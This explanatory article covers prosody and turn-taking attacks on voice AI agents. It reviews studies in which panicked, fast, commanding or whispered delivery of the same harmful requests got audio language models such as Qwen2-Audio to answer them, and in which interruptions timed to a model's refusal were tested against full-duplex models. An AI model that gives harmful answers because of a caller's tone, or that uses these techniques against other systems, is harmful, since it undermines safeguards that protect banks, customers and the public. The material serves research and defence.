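# Prosody and turn-taking attacks on voice AI agents

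## How a voice agent listens, waits and answers

A voice AI agent is a program that holds spoken conversations with people, over the telephone or through an app. Many can also look up accounts, move money and book appointments. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, pace, rhythm and voice quality of speech, as distinct from its words. Turn-taking is the way speakers share a conversation, including how each knows when to start and what happens when both talk at once. Prosody and turn-taking attacks exploit one or both to make an agent do something its operator meant to prevent, such as answering a harmful request or releasing someone else's bank balance.

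A voice agent receives speech as a continuous stream, so it has to detect where a request begins and ends. A text chatbot receives each message whole when the user presses a key, and the message has no tone of voice.

### One call to a bank

Suppose a customer rings her bank and a voice agent answers. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates such agents and divides their calls into two phases. During authentication, the agent checks the caller's identity, for example with a PIN or a security question. During service, it gives balances, goes through past transactions or transfers money. The customer passes the check and says, "Move two hundred pounds to my savings, please."

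When a customer calls her bank, her telephone sends the sound as a stream of short frames. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) used frames of 20 milliseconds and the telephone format of 8,000 samples a second for its simulated freight calls. As frames arrive at the bank, one program checks whether they contain speech, while a speech recogniser writes provisional text. Partway through her request, the customer hesitates after "pounds", perhaps to think which account she wants, and the agent should not answer yet. Then she says "please" and stops. The second silence sounds much like the first, but the agent should now treat her turn as finished.

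The recogniser now finalises the last words and passes the text to a language model. The model calls the bank's transfer tool, receives a confirmation and begins to write a reply. A speech synthesiser starts turning the reply into speech before the model has finished writing it, and sends the audio back over the line. The time from the end of her "please" to the first sound of the answer is the response delay.

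She may also speak during the reply. If she says "mm-hm", the agent should carry on. If she says "no, the other account", it should stop talking and, if still possible, stop the transfer.

### Cascaded, end-to-end and full-duplex designs

The bank's agent in this example is a cascaded agent, which turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model and reads the answer aloud with a speech synthesiser. Engineers can choose, measure and replace each part separately. The drawback is that only text reaches the language model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TASTE2* that this discards emotion and speaking style before they can influence the reply.

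Transcription loses much more than tone. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) built a benchmark in which the caller's words stay fixed while the sound changes. The speech recogniser Whisper left 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events out of its transcripts. Missing a second voice matters to a bank because US guidance on elder fraud treats one coaching the caller as a warning sign. Transcripts also lose sarcasm, so a customer who scornfully says "sounds amazing" to decline an offer appears to have accepted it.

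Prosody can affect a cascaded agent even though the language model never receives the caller's tone. Very fast or slurred speech can change the transcript, and a caller's delivery can change when some cascaded agents answer. Campbell (2026), in *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents*, describes a widely available toolkit whose default detector of turn endings works directly on the sound and uses intonation and rhythm along with the words.

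An end-to-end model works on representations of the sound itself. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Some models convert the audio into continuous numerical vectors, which keep most of the acoustic detail. Others convert it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, similar to the word pieces that text models use, and lose somewhat more detail. Both kinds are audio language models, which take speech or other sound as input and answer in text, speech or both. In both, prosody can in principle affect the answer.

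Whether it does is a separate question. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expressed what sound could add to a task as an "acoustic surplus":

surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T is its transcript and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is close to zero for a question about geography, because the transcript holds everything relevant, but it should be larger for detecting sarcasm.

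Billa then compared end-to-end models with cascades, pairing most of them with a cascade built on the same underlying language model. One of them, Ultravox, classified news stories almost exactly as its matched cascade did, with agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Three open-weight end-to-end models had access to the sound of television dialogue but made little good use of it in recognising emotion. They scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, while the strongest cascade scored 51.8%.

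Newer systems vary in how much they respond to prosody. Mangla tested 28 systems in September 2026, of which 23 could also take the same calls as text. In 11 of the 23, hearing the call changed the system's actions more than it changed those of a pipeline that only read the words. The benchmark is one person's work and relies mostly on synthetic speech, so the exact count is tentative. But some models clearly depend on prosody. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a model that receives numerical descriptions of prosody alongside the text. Without them, its accuracy on questions about the voice fell from 64.8% to 38.1%. A model that ignores tone is harder to manipulate through tone, but it is also less useful when a caller's tone matters.

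A full-duplex model is a speech model that keeps listening while it speaks. It can also be end-to-end, a term that describes what the model receives rather than its timing. A model that is both can keep the caller's prosody, as any end-to-end model can, and also takes in how the caller's speech overlaps with its own. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes a model that works in 160-millisecond chunks, in each of which it has to continue its own speech and produce any signal needed to stop or carry on. Products of this type are harder to inspect. Popoca Moran and colleagues could adjust the turn-ending detector in two cascaded agents, but not in GPT-Live, an OpenAI speech model that listens and speaks without separate stages.

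### Pitch, loudness and speaking rate

Pitch corresponds to the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. Its physical measure is the fundamental frequency, or F0, in hertz (cycles per second). Typical averages are around 120 Hz for an adult man, 210 Hz for an adult woman and 300 Hz for a young child, with wide variation between people. Listeners hear pitch in ratios, so researchers often convert a change into semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys:

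semitones = 12 × log₂(new F0 / old F0)

A man whose voice rises from 120 to 150 Hz at the end of a question has gone up by nearly four semitones. A woman whose voice starts at 210 Hz would have to reach about 262 Hz to make the same rise. A traditional telephone line removes most sound below about 300 Hz, including the fundamental frequency (F0), but the pitch can still be worked out from the spacing of the higher frequencies. Whispered speech has no F0 because the vocal folds do not vibrate.

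Loudness is what a listener perceives, and its nearest physical measure is sound level in decibels. A whisper is about 30 decibels, ordinary conversation at a metre about 60, and a shout 80 or more. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. An agent has no direct access to those levels, since a quiet speaker near the microphone can produce the same signal as a loud one across the room. The software measures the signal against the largest value that the digital format can hold, in units called dBFS:

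level = 20 × log₁₀(root-mean-square of the samples)

The samples run from −1 to 1, so the level of ordinary speech in dBFS is negative. Popoca Moran and colleagues set their caller's recorded speech to −18 dBFS and added line noise at −60 dBFS.

The speaking rate of conversational English is about 150 words per minute, or four to five syllables per second. The customer's eight-word request takes 3.2 seconds at that rate and 2.4 seconds at 200 words per minute. These figures include pauses, so two callers can have the same overall rate even if one speaks slowly and evenly and the other speaks in quick bursts with gaps. The second caller is more likely to cause errors in a system that relies on detecting silence.

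Rhythm and voice quality have no single everyday unit of measurement. Rhythm is the pattern of stress and pauses, and voice quality includes differences such as breathy, creaky or tense speech.

### When to speak and when to stop

Voice activity detection means deciding, for each short stretch of audio, whether someone is speaking. The simplest method sets a threshold on the signal level. Popoca Moran and colleagues used this method to find out when their agents were talking, counting a 20-millisecond frame as speech if it reached −44.3 dBFS. A threshold works on a clean recording, but in a kitchen a dropped pan is louder than a murmured word, so deployed agents generally use a trained classifier instead. Even a perfect detector would count a voice from a television as speech, because it would not show who was speaking or to whom.

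Campbell explains that if the agent is silent, the software next checks whether the user has finished speaking, and if the agent is already talking, the software checks whether the user is interrupting.

Endpointing means deciding that the user's turn is over and the agent may answer. The crudest method is a fixed timeout, but a short one cuts off people who pause to think, and a long one delays every reply. Picovoice's *Voice UX*, a vendor's guide, describes how the user's words can help: "I want to pay my" is clearly unfinished, and "I want to pay my bill" is probably complete. Many systems combine such clues with a minimum and a maximum wait. Campbell's sample settings are a minimum of 0.3 seconds and a maximum of 2.5 seconds.

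After 100 milliseconds of silence, the TASTE2 voice agent checks whether the user has finished speaking. Its language model estimates the probability that the next item in the conversation is the marker that closes the user's turn, and one of the system's two tests is whether that probability exceeds 0.3. If neither test indicates an ending, the agent stays silent until more speech comes in.

Across ten languages, the most common gap between speakers is between 0 and 200 milliseconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues take this to mean that listeners plan their reply while the other person is still talking, rather than waiting for silence. Some agents similarly start composing an answer before it is certain that the user has finished, and discard it if the user continues.

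A barge-in is user speech that interrupts the agent while it is talking. The agent has to stop the sound and clear any audio waiting to play, and it also has to cancel the related work. In the bank call, an agent that falls silent at "no, the other account" but leaves the transfer request running has handled only half of the interruption. The agent also has to react quickly. The TASTE2 agent does so by stopping as soon as it detects a voice, before the recogniser has produced any text, but at that moment it cannot tell what the voice is saying.

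Listeners often make short sounds, such as "mm-hm", without wanting to take the turn. These sounds, called backchannels, make real interruptions harder to recognise. Campbell describes two ways of configuring interruptions. In the simpler one, the agent stops whenever it detects speech. The other uses a model trained to tell barge-ins from backchannels by their sound. The full-duplex model in *DuplexSLA* makes this distinction internally, labelling the user's speech as an interruption or a backchannel while the model keeps speaking.

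An interruption can also leave the agent with a false record of the conversation, because the language model may have written three sentences when the caller has heard only one. *What Did I Just Say?* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by feeding the model the speech that was actually played. More simply, the TASTE2 agent adds words to the conversation history only after it has delivered the matching audio.

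### The response delay in milliseconds

Engineers also call the response delay "time to first audio". Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, write it as a sum:

response delay = endpointing + transcription + first model output + first synthesised sound + playout

Transcription here means only the time needed to settle the final words, because most of the text already exists. Playout is the time for the sound to reach the listener and start playing. Mukherjee and colleagues, who work at the healthcare voice company Hippocratic AI, estimate that endpointing and transcription together take 150 to 300 milliseconds and synthesis takes 100 to 200. Their target for the language model is about 500. The illustrative example below uses round numbers within those ranges, assumes 50 milliseconds for playout, and does not describe any particular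 product.

| Stage | Time added (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Endpointing | 200 | 200 |
| Transcription of the last words | 50 | 250 |
| First output from the language model | 500 | 750 |
| First synthesised sound | 150 | 900 |
| Playout | 50 | 950 |

The sum holds only if each stage waits for the one before. If the recogniser settles the last words during the 200-millisecond endpointing wait, transcription adds nothing and the total falls to 900 milliseconds. If the language model also starts on the provisional text 100 milliseconds before the endpoint, the total falls to 800. But tool calls added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in the agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, so a transfer could bring the customer's wait to nearly two seconds.

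Real delays are often longer than the example. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues (TASTE2) timed three commercial apps, which averaged 1.37 seconds for ChatGPT Voice, 2.31 for Grok and 4.03 for Gemini Live. They took only five measurements per app, so the ranking is unreliable, but all three averages were much longer than the human gap. In the Spanish phone calls, the median wait for an answer was 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. The microphone usually stays open during the wait, and sound that arrives before the agent has closed the user's turn can become part of that turn.

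### Who can attack, and through which channel

An attack can use three channels: delivery, which is how the words sound; interruption, which is speech that arrives while the agent is talking; and the response delay, which is the gap after the user's last word, when someone can add more sound. Which channels an attacker can reach depends on their position relative to the conversation.

The caller has the most freedom. *AudioJailbreak*, by Chen and colleagues, uses the term "strong adversary" for someone who controls the whole spoken prompt. In the bank call, this would be a fraudster who dials the number and chooses every word, its tone and its timing. The victim is the bank or the customer whom the fraudster impersonates.

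A bystander adds sound to another person's turn. The "weak adversary" in the same paper is such a bystander, who can play audio after the user has spoken but does not know in advance what the user will say or for how long. Here the victim is the legitimate customer. Because she is present, the added sound may have to escape her notice as well as work on the model.

Neither category quite covers an attacker who plants sound in media the agent hears, such as a radio advertisement playing behind the caller or a voicemail the agent has to summarise. This attacker prepares the recording in advance and cannot react to the conversation. The last row of the table is an inference from how agents process sound, not an experimental result.

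| Attacker | Delivery | Interruption | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Full control of the voice making the request | Yes | Yes, by speaking again after appearing to finish |
| Bystander | Only of the added sound; the user's own voice stays the same | Yes, if the agent accepts the sound as user speech | Yes, if the sound arrives in time |
| Person who plants sound in media | Only of the recording | Only if the recording happens to play while the agent talks | Only if the recording happens to play in the gap |

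The table shows where an attacker has an opportunity. An agent that separates its caller's voice from other sounds would remove much of the opportunity in the second and third rows, though such separation is imperfect. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the component that picks out the main speaker had an error rate of 15.0% on real calls with a commercial recogniser and 2.4% with their own. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, measured on ordinary patients rather than on people trying to deceive it.

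When an attacker can interrupt also depends on access to the software. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) tested interruptions of full-duplex models with two kinds of timing. One used a fixed delay after the audible end of the request, which any caller could attempt. The other waited for words of refusal in the model's running text. A telephone caller cannot see that text but could still listen for a refusal and interrupt, though later.

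### Counting a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of trials, or of distinct requests, in which the attack produced the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a tester tries ten harmful requests ten times each, and 20 of the 100 trials succeed, with at least one success on eight of the requests. The rate is then 20% by trial but 80% by request. Repetition alone can create such a gap. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

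Studies also differ in what they count as a trial. Roh and colleagues count one harmful request and the model's whole response. They include every trial, even those in which the planned interruption never took place because the model produced no words of refusal. For attacks on authentication, Li and colleagues divide successful bypasses by total attempts, and each attempt is an entire conversation in which the attacker can change tactics from turn to turn. A rate of 30% in one study is therefore not directly comparable with 30% in the other.

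An attack's success rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because some models comply with harmful requests even without interruption or manipulation. Roh and colleagues tested four models on one set of requests, and the rate without interruption ranged from 6.5% to 41.2%. A 40% rate under attack would be a serious finding for the model with the 6.5% baseline, but it would show no increase for the model already at 41.2%.

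## The same words in a different tone or at a different pace

To measure how much an attacker gains by changing tone or pace, researchers run a matched-text test, in which the words stay fixed and only the delivery changes. If a model refuses a harmful request in a calm voice but answers the same request in a panicked one, the wording cannot explain the difference. A cascaded agent that transcribes both recordings correctly passes identical text to its language model, so these tests mainly concern end-to-end models.

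### One hundred requests in six deliveries

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections for testing whether models refuse such requests. The requests covered violence, illegal activity, hate speech, self-harm, misinformation and violations of privacy. The researchers used a commercial speech synthesiser to produce 600 recordings, with each request read in six deliveries: neutral, panicked, angry, fast, commanding and whispered. They call their procedure PJ-Break.

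Before comparing the models, Qian and Li removed five requests. Three had recordings whose transcripts showed an error rate of 5% or more against the intended words, one had poor audio, and one duplicated another request. They also brought every recording to the same overall loudness so that the panicked and angry voices would not be louder than the others. The two main models they tested were Qwen2-Audio, whose weights are public, and the audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

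Three automatic judges assessed the answers: a general language model, a classifier for unsafe text, and a keyword search. An answer counted as harmful if at least two judges classified it as harmful and it contained more than 50 tokens of harmful content, not counting any refusal. Three people also labelled a sample of 200 answers. Their majority label agreed with the automatic verdict at 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement among the three people was similar, at 0.78. Misinformation caused the most disagreement.

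Qwen2-Audio gave these results:

| Delivery | Requests with a harmful answer, out of 95 | Share of requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| Any of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Each of the first six rows covers one attempt per request, so the attack success rate is the same by trial and by request. The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of its six recordings produced a harmful answer. Typed versions of the requests succeeded 4 times out of 95, the same total as calm speech. Panicked speech succeeded more than nine times as often.

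### Most deliveries worked on the same requests

Six attempts might be expected to reach far more requests than one. If the six deliveries succeeded independently of one another, the chance that a request withstood all of them would be the product of the six failure rates:

1 − (91/95 × 57/95 × 60/95 × 63/95 × 66/95 × 67/95) ≈ 0.88

On that assumption, the six deliveries together would have reached 84 of the 95 requests, or about 88%, but they reached 44. Panic alone reached 38, so the other five deliveries added only six.

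The deliveries mostly succeeded on the same requests. The table shows 166 successes across 44 requests, so nearly four of the six deliveries worked on each of these requests on average. None worked on the other 51. Qian and Li correctly describe the success patterns as "partially complementary", but the patterns overlap much more than they differ. This suggests that Qwen2-Audio only narrowly refuses some requests, and that many kinds of unusual delivery are enough to make it answer them.

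### GPT-4o and the effect of extra attempts

GPT-4o was harder to manipulate. It gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with 2.1% for the neutral recordings, which had only one attempt per request. Qian and Li don't report GPT-4o's results for each delivery separately, so part of the increase could come from making six attempts instead of one.

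If six neutral attempts are independent and each has a 2.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 12% of requests (1 − 0.979⁶). The table below shows the same calculation for all four models that Qian and Li tested. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google, and SALMONN, a research model, the calculation uses the higher of the published baseline figures, on the assumption that these also come from single attempts.

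| Model | One baseline attempt | Six independent baseline attempts (calculated) | Any of the six deliveries (observed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.2% | 23% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 12% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.4% | 19% | 21.2% |
| SALMONN | 7.2% | 36% | 39.8% |

The figures in the calculated column are probably too high, because repeated attempts on one request tend to succeed or fail together, as the overlap on Qwen2-Audio shows. Tone may well have affected the other three models, but the published figures for those models do not separate its effect from that of repetition, and Qian and Li treat Gemini and SALMONN as descriptive checks. The evidence for Qwen2-Audio is much stronger because each delivery beat the neutral voice with a single attempt.

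### An emotional voice compared with emotional words

People who sound frightened usually also use words that express fear. To separate the effects of tone and wording, Qian and Li tested four combinations of the two on Qwen2-Audio. The emotional wording added urgency, anger or a claim of authority to the request without changing its meaning.

| | Neutral voice | Emotional voice |
|---|---:|---:|
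| Neutral words | 4 of 95 | 44 of 95 |
| Emotional words | 11 of 95 | 48 of 95 |

Emotional wording in a neutral voice added seven successes, and neutral wording in an emotional voice added forty. Using emotional wording and an emotional voice together added only four more, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Comparing 11 with 44 may overstate the effect of the voice. The 44 matches the number of requests that succeeded with at least one of the six deliveries, which suggests that each request had six attempts. Qian and Li do not state how many attempts the emotional wording received. If it received one, it should be compared with a single delivery. Panic succeeded with 38 requests, and whispering, the least successful of the five unusual deliveries, succeeded with 28. Both are still far above 11, so the conclusion holds, but only for the simple additions that the researchers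 wrote, not for every way of making a request more persuasive.

### What else changed along with the tone

Each delivery changed several properties of the sound at once. The panicked recordings had 2.4 times the pitch variance of the neutral ones and were faster, at 185 words per minute against 150. The angry recordings differed in the same two ways, but by less. These results therefore don't show whether pitch or pace had the larger effect, or whether the combination mattered.

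The fast delivery comes closest to changing pace alone. Its pace rose to 235 words per minute, while its pitch variance was 1.1 times that of neutral speech. It succeeded on 32 requests, so pace seems able to weaken refusals without much change in pitch. However, fast and whispered speech are also harder to recognise. The transcript check removed the clearest recognition failures, but Qwen2-Audio may still have misrecognised words that the checking program transcribed correctly.

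Qian and Li used a man's voice for the commanding recordings because the synthesiser could not make the woman's voice in the other five deliveries low enough. A speaker's gender can affect refusals. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audio language models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and some models' refusal rates changed when only the gender of the voice changed. Some of the 29 successes for the commanding voice could therefore come from the speaker and not the tone. The other five deliveries (the neutral baseline, panic, anger, speed and whispering) all used the same woman's voice, and together they still succeeded on 40 requests.

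All of the main recordings came from one synthesiser, so the model may have reacted to a flaw in the synthesiser's emotional speech. To check this, Qian and Li asked three people to record the same 20 requests. Coached panic succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings (41.7%) and a commanding tone in 19 of 60 (31.7%), close to the synthetic rates of 40.0% and 30.5%. Because each set of 60 recordings uses only 20 requests and three speakers, it provides far fewer than 60 independent tests. The paper also gives no rate for the same people speaking neutrally.

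Qian and Li also played some recordings through a smartphone one metre from the microphone, in a quiet room. The attack still worked, but less often than with a direct digital recording. They do not report the counts, so how much less often is unknown. They also did not test the attack over a telephone line, which carries a narrower range of frequencies and would make it harder for a fraudster.

### Six emotions at three strengths

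Nine months earlier, in October 2025, a larger study had found a smaller and less regular effect. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues) used all 520 requests in AdvBench. A synthesiser read each request in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. It used acted recordings as a guide to the emotions and kept the speaker's characteristics fixed. This produced 16 recordings of each request, or 8,320 in all.

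At least three listeners, who had each passed a trial with 95% accuracy, labelled the emotion and intensity of each emotional recording. If they did not all agree, the researchers synthesised the recording again. A weak result is therefore unlikely to have come from emotions that people could not hear.

Feng and colleagues tested ten models and scored the answers in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers that contain no standard refusal phrase. The unsafe rate is the share that another language model judged both to follow the request and to contain harmful information. For the 7-billion-parameter version of SALMONN, an angry voice raised the non-refusal rate from 82.7% to 91.3% but lowered the unsafe rate from 34.2% to 22.3%. Counting only missing refusals would have made anger look like a successful attack, even though the model gave fewer harmful answers.

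The table below gives the unsafe rate by trial. For each model, Feng and colleagues chose the emotion with the highest average unsafe rate and compared its three intensities.

| Model | Neutral | Emotion with the highest rate | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | Sadness | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.4% | Fear | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | Sadness | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
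| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7% | Disgust | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1% | Disgust | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3% | Anger | 3.5% | 3.7% | 16.9% |
| SpeechGPT | 17.5% | Sadness | 15.6% | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2% | Happiness | 34.6% | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.0% | Anger | 71.0% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9% | Disgust | 88.1% | 72.3% | 82.7% |

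The emotion with the highest unsafe rate differed between models. Averaged over three intensities, anger raised the unsafe rate in three models compared with a neutral voice, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B had a higher unsafe rate with the neutral voice than the average for any of the five emotions.

Feng and colleagues conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous, but the table gives this only modest support. Medium intensity produced the highest unsafe rate in five of the ten models, low intensity in two and high intensity in two, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rate did not change. Several of the differences are tiny. Qwen2-Audio, for example, gave unsafe answers to 18 of 520 requests at medium sadness and 13 at high sadness. The two largest changes between intensities also don't fit the conclusion. For SALMONN 13B, medium disgust had the lowest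 unsafe rate of the three intensities, almost 16 percentage points below mild disgust. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, strong anger produced 88 unsafe answers, while mild anger produced 18. The results do support the weaker claim that a more extreme performance of an emotion does not reliably make a better attack.

### Agreement on the effect, conflict over its size

The experiments with synthetic speech at different strengths and those with synthetic speech in six broad deliveries both show that a model can treat the same words differently when the voice changes, and that models differ widely from one another. But their results for Qwen2-Audio conflict sharply. It gave harmful answers to 35 of 95 angry requests in the test by Qian and Li, but to only about 18 of 1,560 angry recordings in the test by Feng and colleagues, where its rate was slightly lower for the angry voice than for the neutral one.

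Several differences between the studies could contribute. Qian and Li included requests from HarmBench as well as AdvBench. They used a commercial synthesiser, and their panicked voice may have been more extreme than one that imitates an actor's fear. Feng and colleagues sent the model a text instruction along with the speech and had it always choose the most probable next token, which removes random variation. Their judge also required the answer to follow the request.

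The neutral rates were both low, at 4.2% and 1.5%, but the angry rates were 36.8% and 1.2%. An easier set of requests or a more lenient judge should have raised the neutral rate too, so the cause of the disagreement must have affected mainly the emotional recordings. The synthesiser is a likely cause. Running one team's recordings through the other's procedure would test this. Feng and colleagues have published their dataset, but Qian and Li have withheld their dataset and code to avoid making the attack easier to reproduce.

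Until someone resolves the conflict, 40% is best read as the rate for one set of panicked recordings on one model, not as a general estimate of how often panicked speech defeats audio language models.

### Why delivery might weaken a refusal

Qian and Li suggest that emotionally intense speech may be uncommon in safety training, when developers teach a model which requests to refuse. A model that has mostly learned to refuse typed or calmly spoken requests might not refuse the same requests in a very different-sounding voice. Researchers call this kind of difference between training data and later inputs distribution shift.

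The results across deliveries fit this explanation fairly well. The panicked voice was faster than the neutral one and more varied in pitch, while the whispered voice was slower and, as far as software can track pitch in a whisper, less varied. Both weakened refusals despite these opposite changes, and both departed from ordinary speech. If any unfamiliar delivery weakens the same narrow refusals, that would also explain why the successful requests overlapped heavily across deliveries.

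But Qian and Li did not examine the models' training data. Some evidence suggests that emotional voices are missing from safety *testing*. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes an evaluation that deliberately used a single neutral American voice so that tone would not affect the results. This makes sense for comparing speech with text, but the evaluation would miss an attack through tone. It is also not direct evidence about training. Unfamiliarity does not explain why SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B were less safe with a neutral voice than with emotional voices on average. A developer could test the unfamiliarity explanation by training two otherwise identical models and including emotional versions of the refused requests in only one of the training sets.

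Another possibility is that the model treats distress as a crisis and puts immediate help ahead of refusal. Panic was the most successful delivery, and self-harm was the most vulnerable category. The model gave harmful answers to 10 of 15 self-harm requests across the six deliveries. Qian and Li consider that result consistent with a crisis response.

The evidence for this is weak. Requests about illegal activity succeeded nearly as often, at 10 of 17, although few people would hear them as calls for help. The self-harm result rests on only 15 requests, and one of the six categories would rank first even if they did not really differ. A crisis also does not explain why fast, commanding and whispered speech worked. In text, emotion can even have the opposite effect. *EmoRSS* (2026) deals with language models that refuse too many requests when the wording is emotional.

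To treat a voice as a sign of crisis, a model must also register the emotion in it. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless questions about dangerous tools, such as how to use a newly sharpened kitchen knife, asked in an angry voice. A careful assistant would acknowledge the anger and try to calm the speaker before answering, or instead of answering. GPT-4o's audio model never did. When asked directly whether the speaker sounded angry or neutral, it recognised the anger only 26.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for people. The test covered anger rather than panic and did not include Qwen2-Audio, but a model that usually misses open anger is unlikely to reason in a sophisticated way about a caller's distress.

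### Signs of a weaker refusal inside the model

Qian and Li also looked inside Qwen2-Audio. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" from the difference between the average activations for requests that a model refuses and those for requests that it answers:

refusal direction = mean activation when refusing − mean activation when answering

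New activations with a positive value along this direction resemble those of a refusal, and those with a negative value resemble those of an answer. In Qwen2-Audio, neutral recordings averaged +0.42. The average fell to −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for the commanding voice and −0.31 for panic. On a separate set of 200 examples, emotional speech reduced the similarity between the model's activations and a typical refusal from 0.92 to 0.65, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

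The researchers then looked for the part of the model most closely connected with the change. Qwen2-Audio's language model has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position in the input to another. For each of the 784 heads, Qian and Li multiplied two numbers:

score = accuracy in separating harmful from refusal-like activations × size of the shift between neutral and panicked speech

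Accuracy here is an area-under-the-curve score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Head 11 in layer 14 ranked first, with 0.81 for accuracy and 0.27 for the shift. On examples not used in the selection, the researchers replaced that head's activations with those from benign input, and the model produced harmful answers less often. Random activations made little difference, and a half-and-half mixture had an intermediate effect.

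This experiment is more informative than measuring activations alone because it changes something inside the model and observes the result, but it is still exploratory. The score selected the head partly because it reacted to panic, so that reaction is not a new finding. Qian and Li studied only one model and do not report the number of harmful answers before and after the replacement. They call the head a candidate and do not claim that it is the cause.

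The refusal values also do not closely match the attack results. The commanding voice moved further from refusal than fast speech did, but it succeeded on fewer requests, 29 against 32. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps. When researchers removed a refusal direction from several models, a model's first token could lean towards compliance without a harmful answer following. The share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from none to 75%, depending on the model.

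A clearly weaker refusal signal would describe what happens in the model when an attack succeeds, but it would not show whether unfamiliar speech or a crisis response was the cause, because either could weaken the signal. Separating the two would require some recordings that are unusual but not distressed, and others that are distressed but not unusual. The fast and whispered recordings are a start on the first kind, and their results favour unfamiliarity as the explanation.

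### Newer voice models

Both attack studies tested models that are old by late 2026 standards. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4o's audio model before they could run their follow-up tests. There appear to be no published matched-text attacks on the voice models current in October 2026, and so no panic or speed figures for them. The closest evidence comes from two broader benchmarks.

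Wang and colleagues compared how often models refused the same openly harmful requests in calm voices and in varied ones. The newest models they tested were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. In English, the variation made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of the requests in calm voices and 92.3% in varied voices, and no model's refusal rate fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. In Chinese, Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop, from 88.1% to 84.7%.

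These averages mix emotion with accent, age, gender and background noise, so they could hide an effect of anger or fear, though probably not a very large one. About one in nine of the English reference recordings that set the style of the varied voices was angry or fearful. If the researchers used the recordings evenly, a 35-point fall in the refusal rate for those voices would have lowered the overall rate by about 4 points. An effect as large as the one on Qwen2-Audio therefore seems unlikely in these models, at least for plain requests in English.

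In *AOR-Bench*, Yang and colleagues varied emotion separately, but with requests that a model should answer. They combined alarming speech with background sounds that made it innocent, such as the noise of an emergency response. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of these requests in a neutral voice, 45.5% in a fearful one and 44.5% in a happy one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals rose slightly, from 65.8% in a neutral voice to 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. Faster speech made the Gemini model refuse more and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less. Yang and colleagues found no pattern that held across models and suggest that current systems may not perceive fine differences in speech well enough to respond to them.

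If that is right, better emotion recognition could make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recognised anger 64.3% of the time, more than twice the rate of GPT-4o's audio model. It acted on the anger in only 16.3% of cases, and in 32% when a written note stated that the speaker was agitated. So the model usually fails to respond appropriately even when it is given the emotion in text. A developer who trains a model to be more sensitive to callers' feelings also has to teach it which decisions those feelings should not change.

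## Delivery combined with persona, story and repeated attempts

An attacker who can choose the voice can usually also choose the words and try again after a refusal. Most papers on attacks against audio language models combine these techniques and report a single success rate. Researchers have to remove one technique at a time to measure how much the voice contributed, and several studies allow at least part of that comparison.

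### Emotional wording, emotional voices and a choice of speaker

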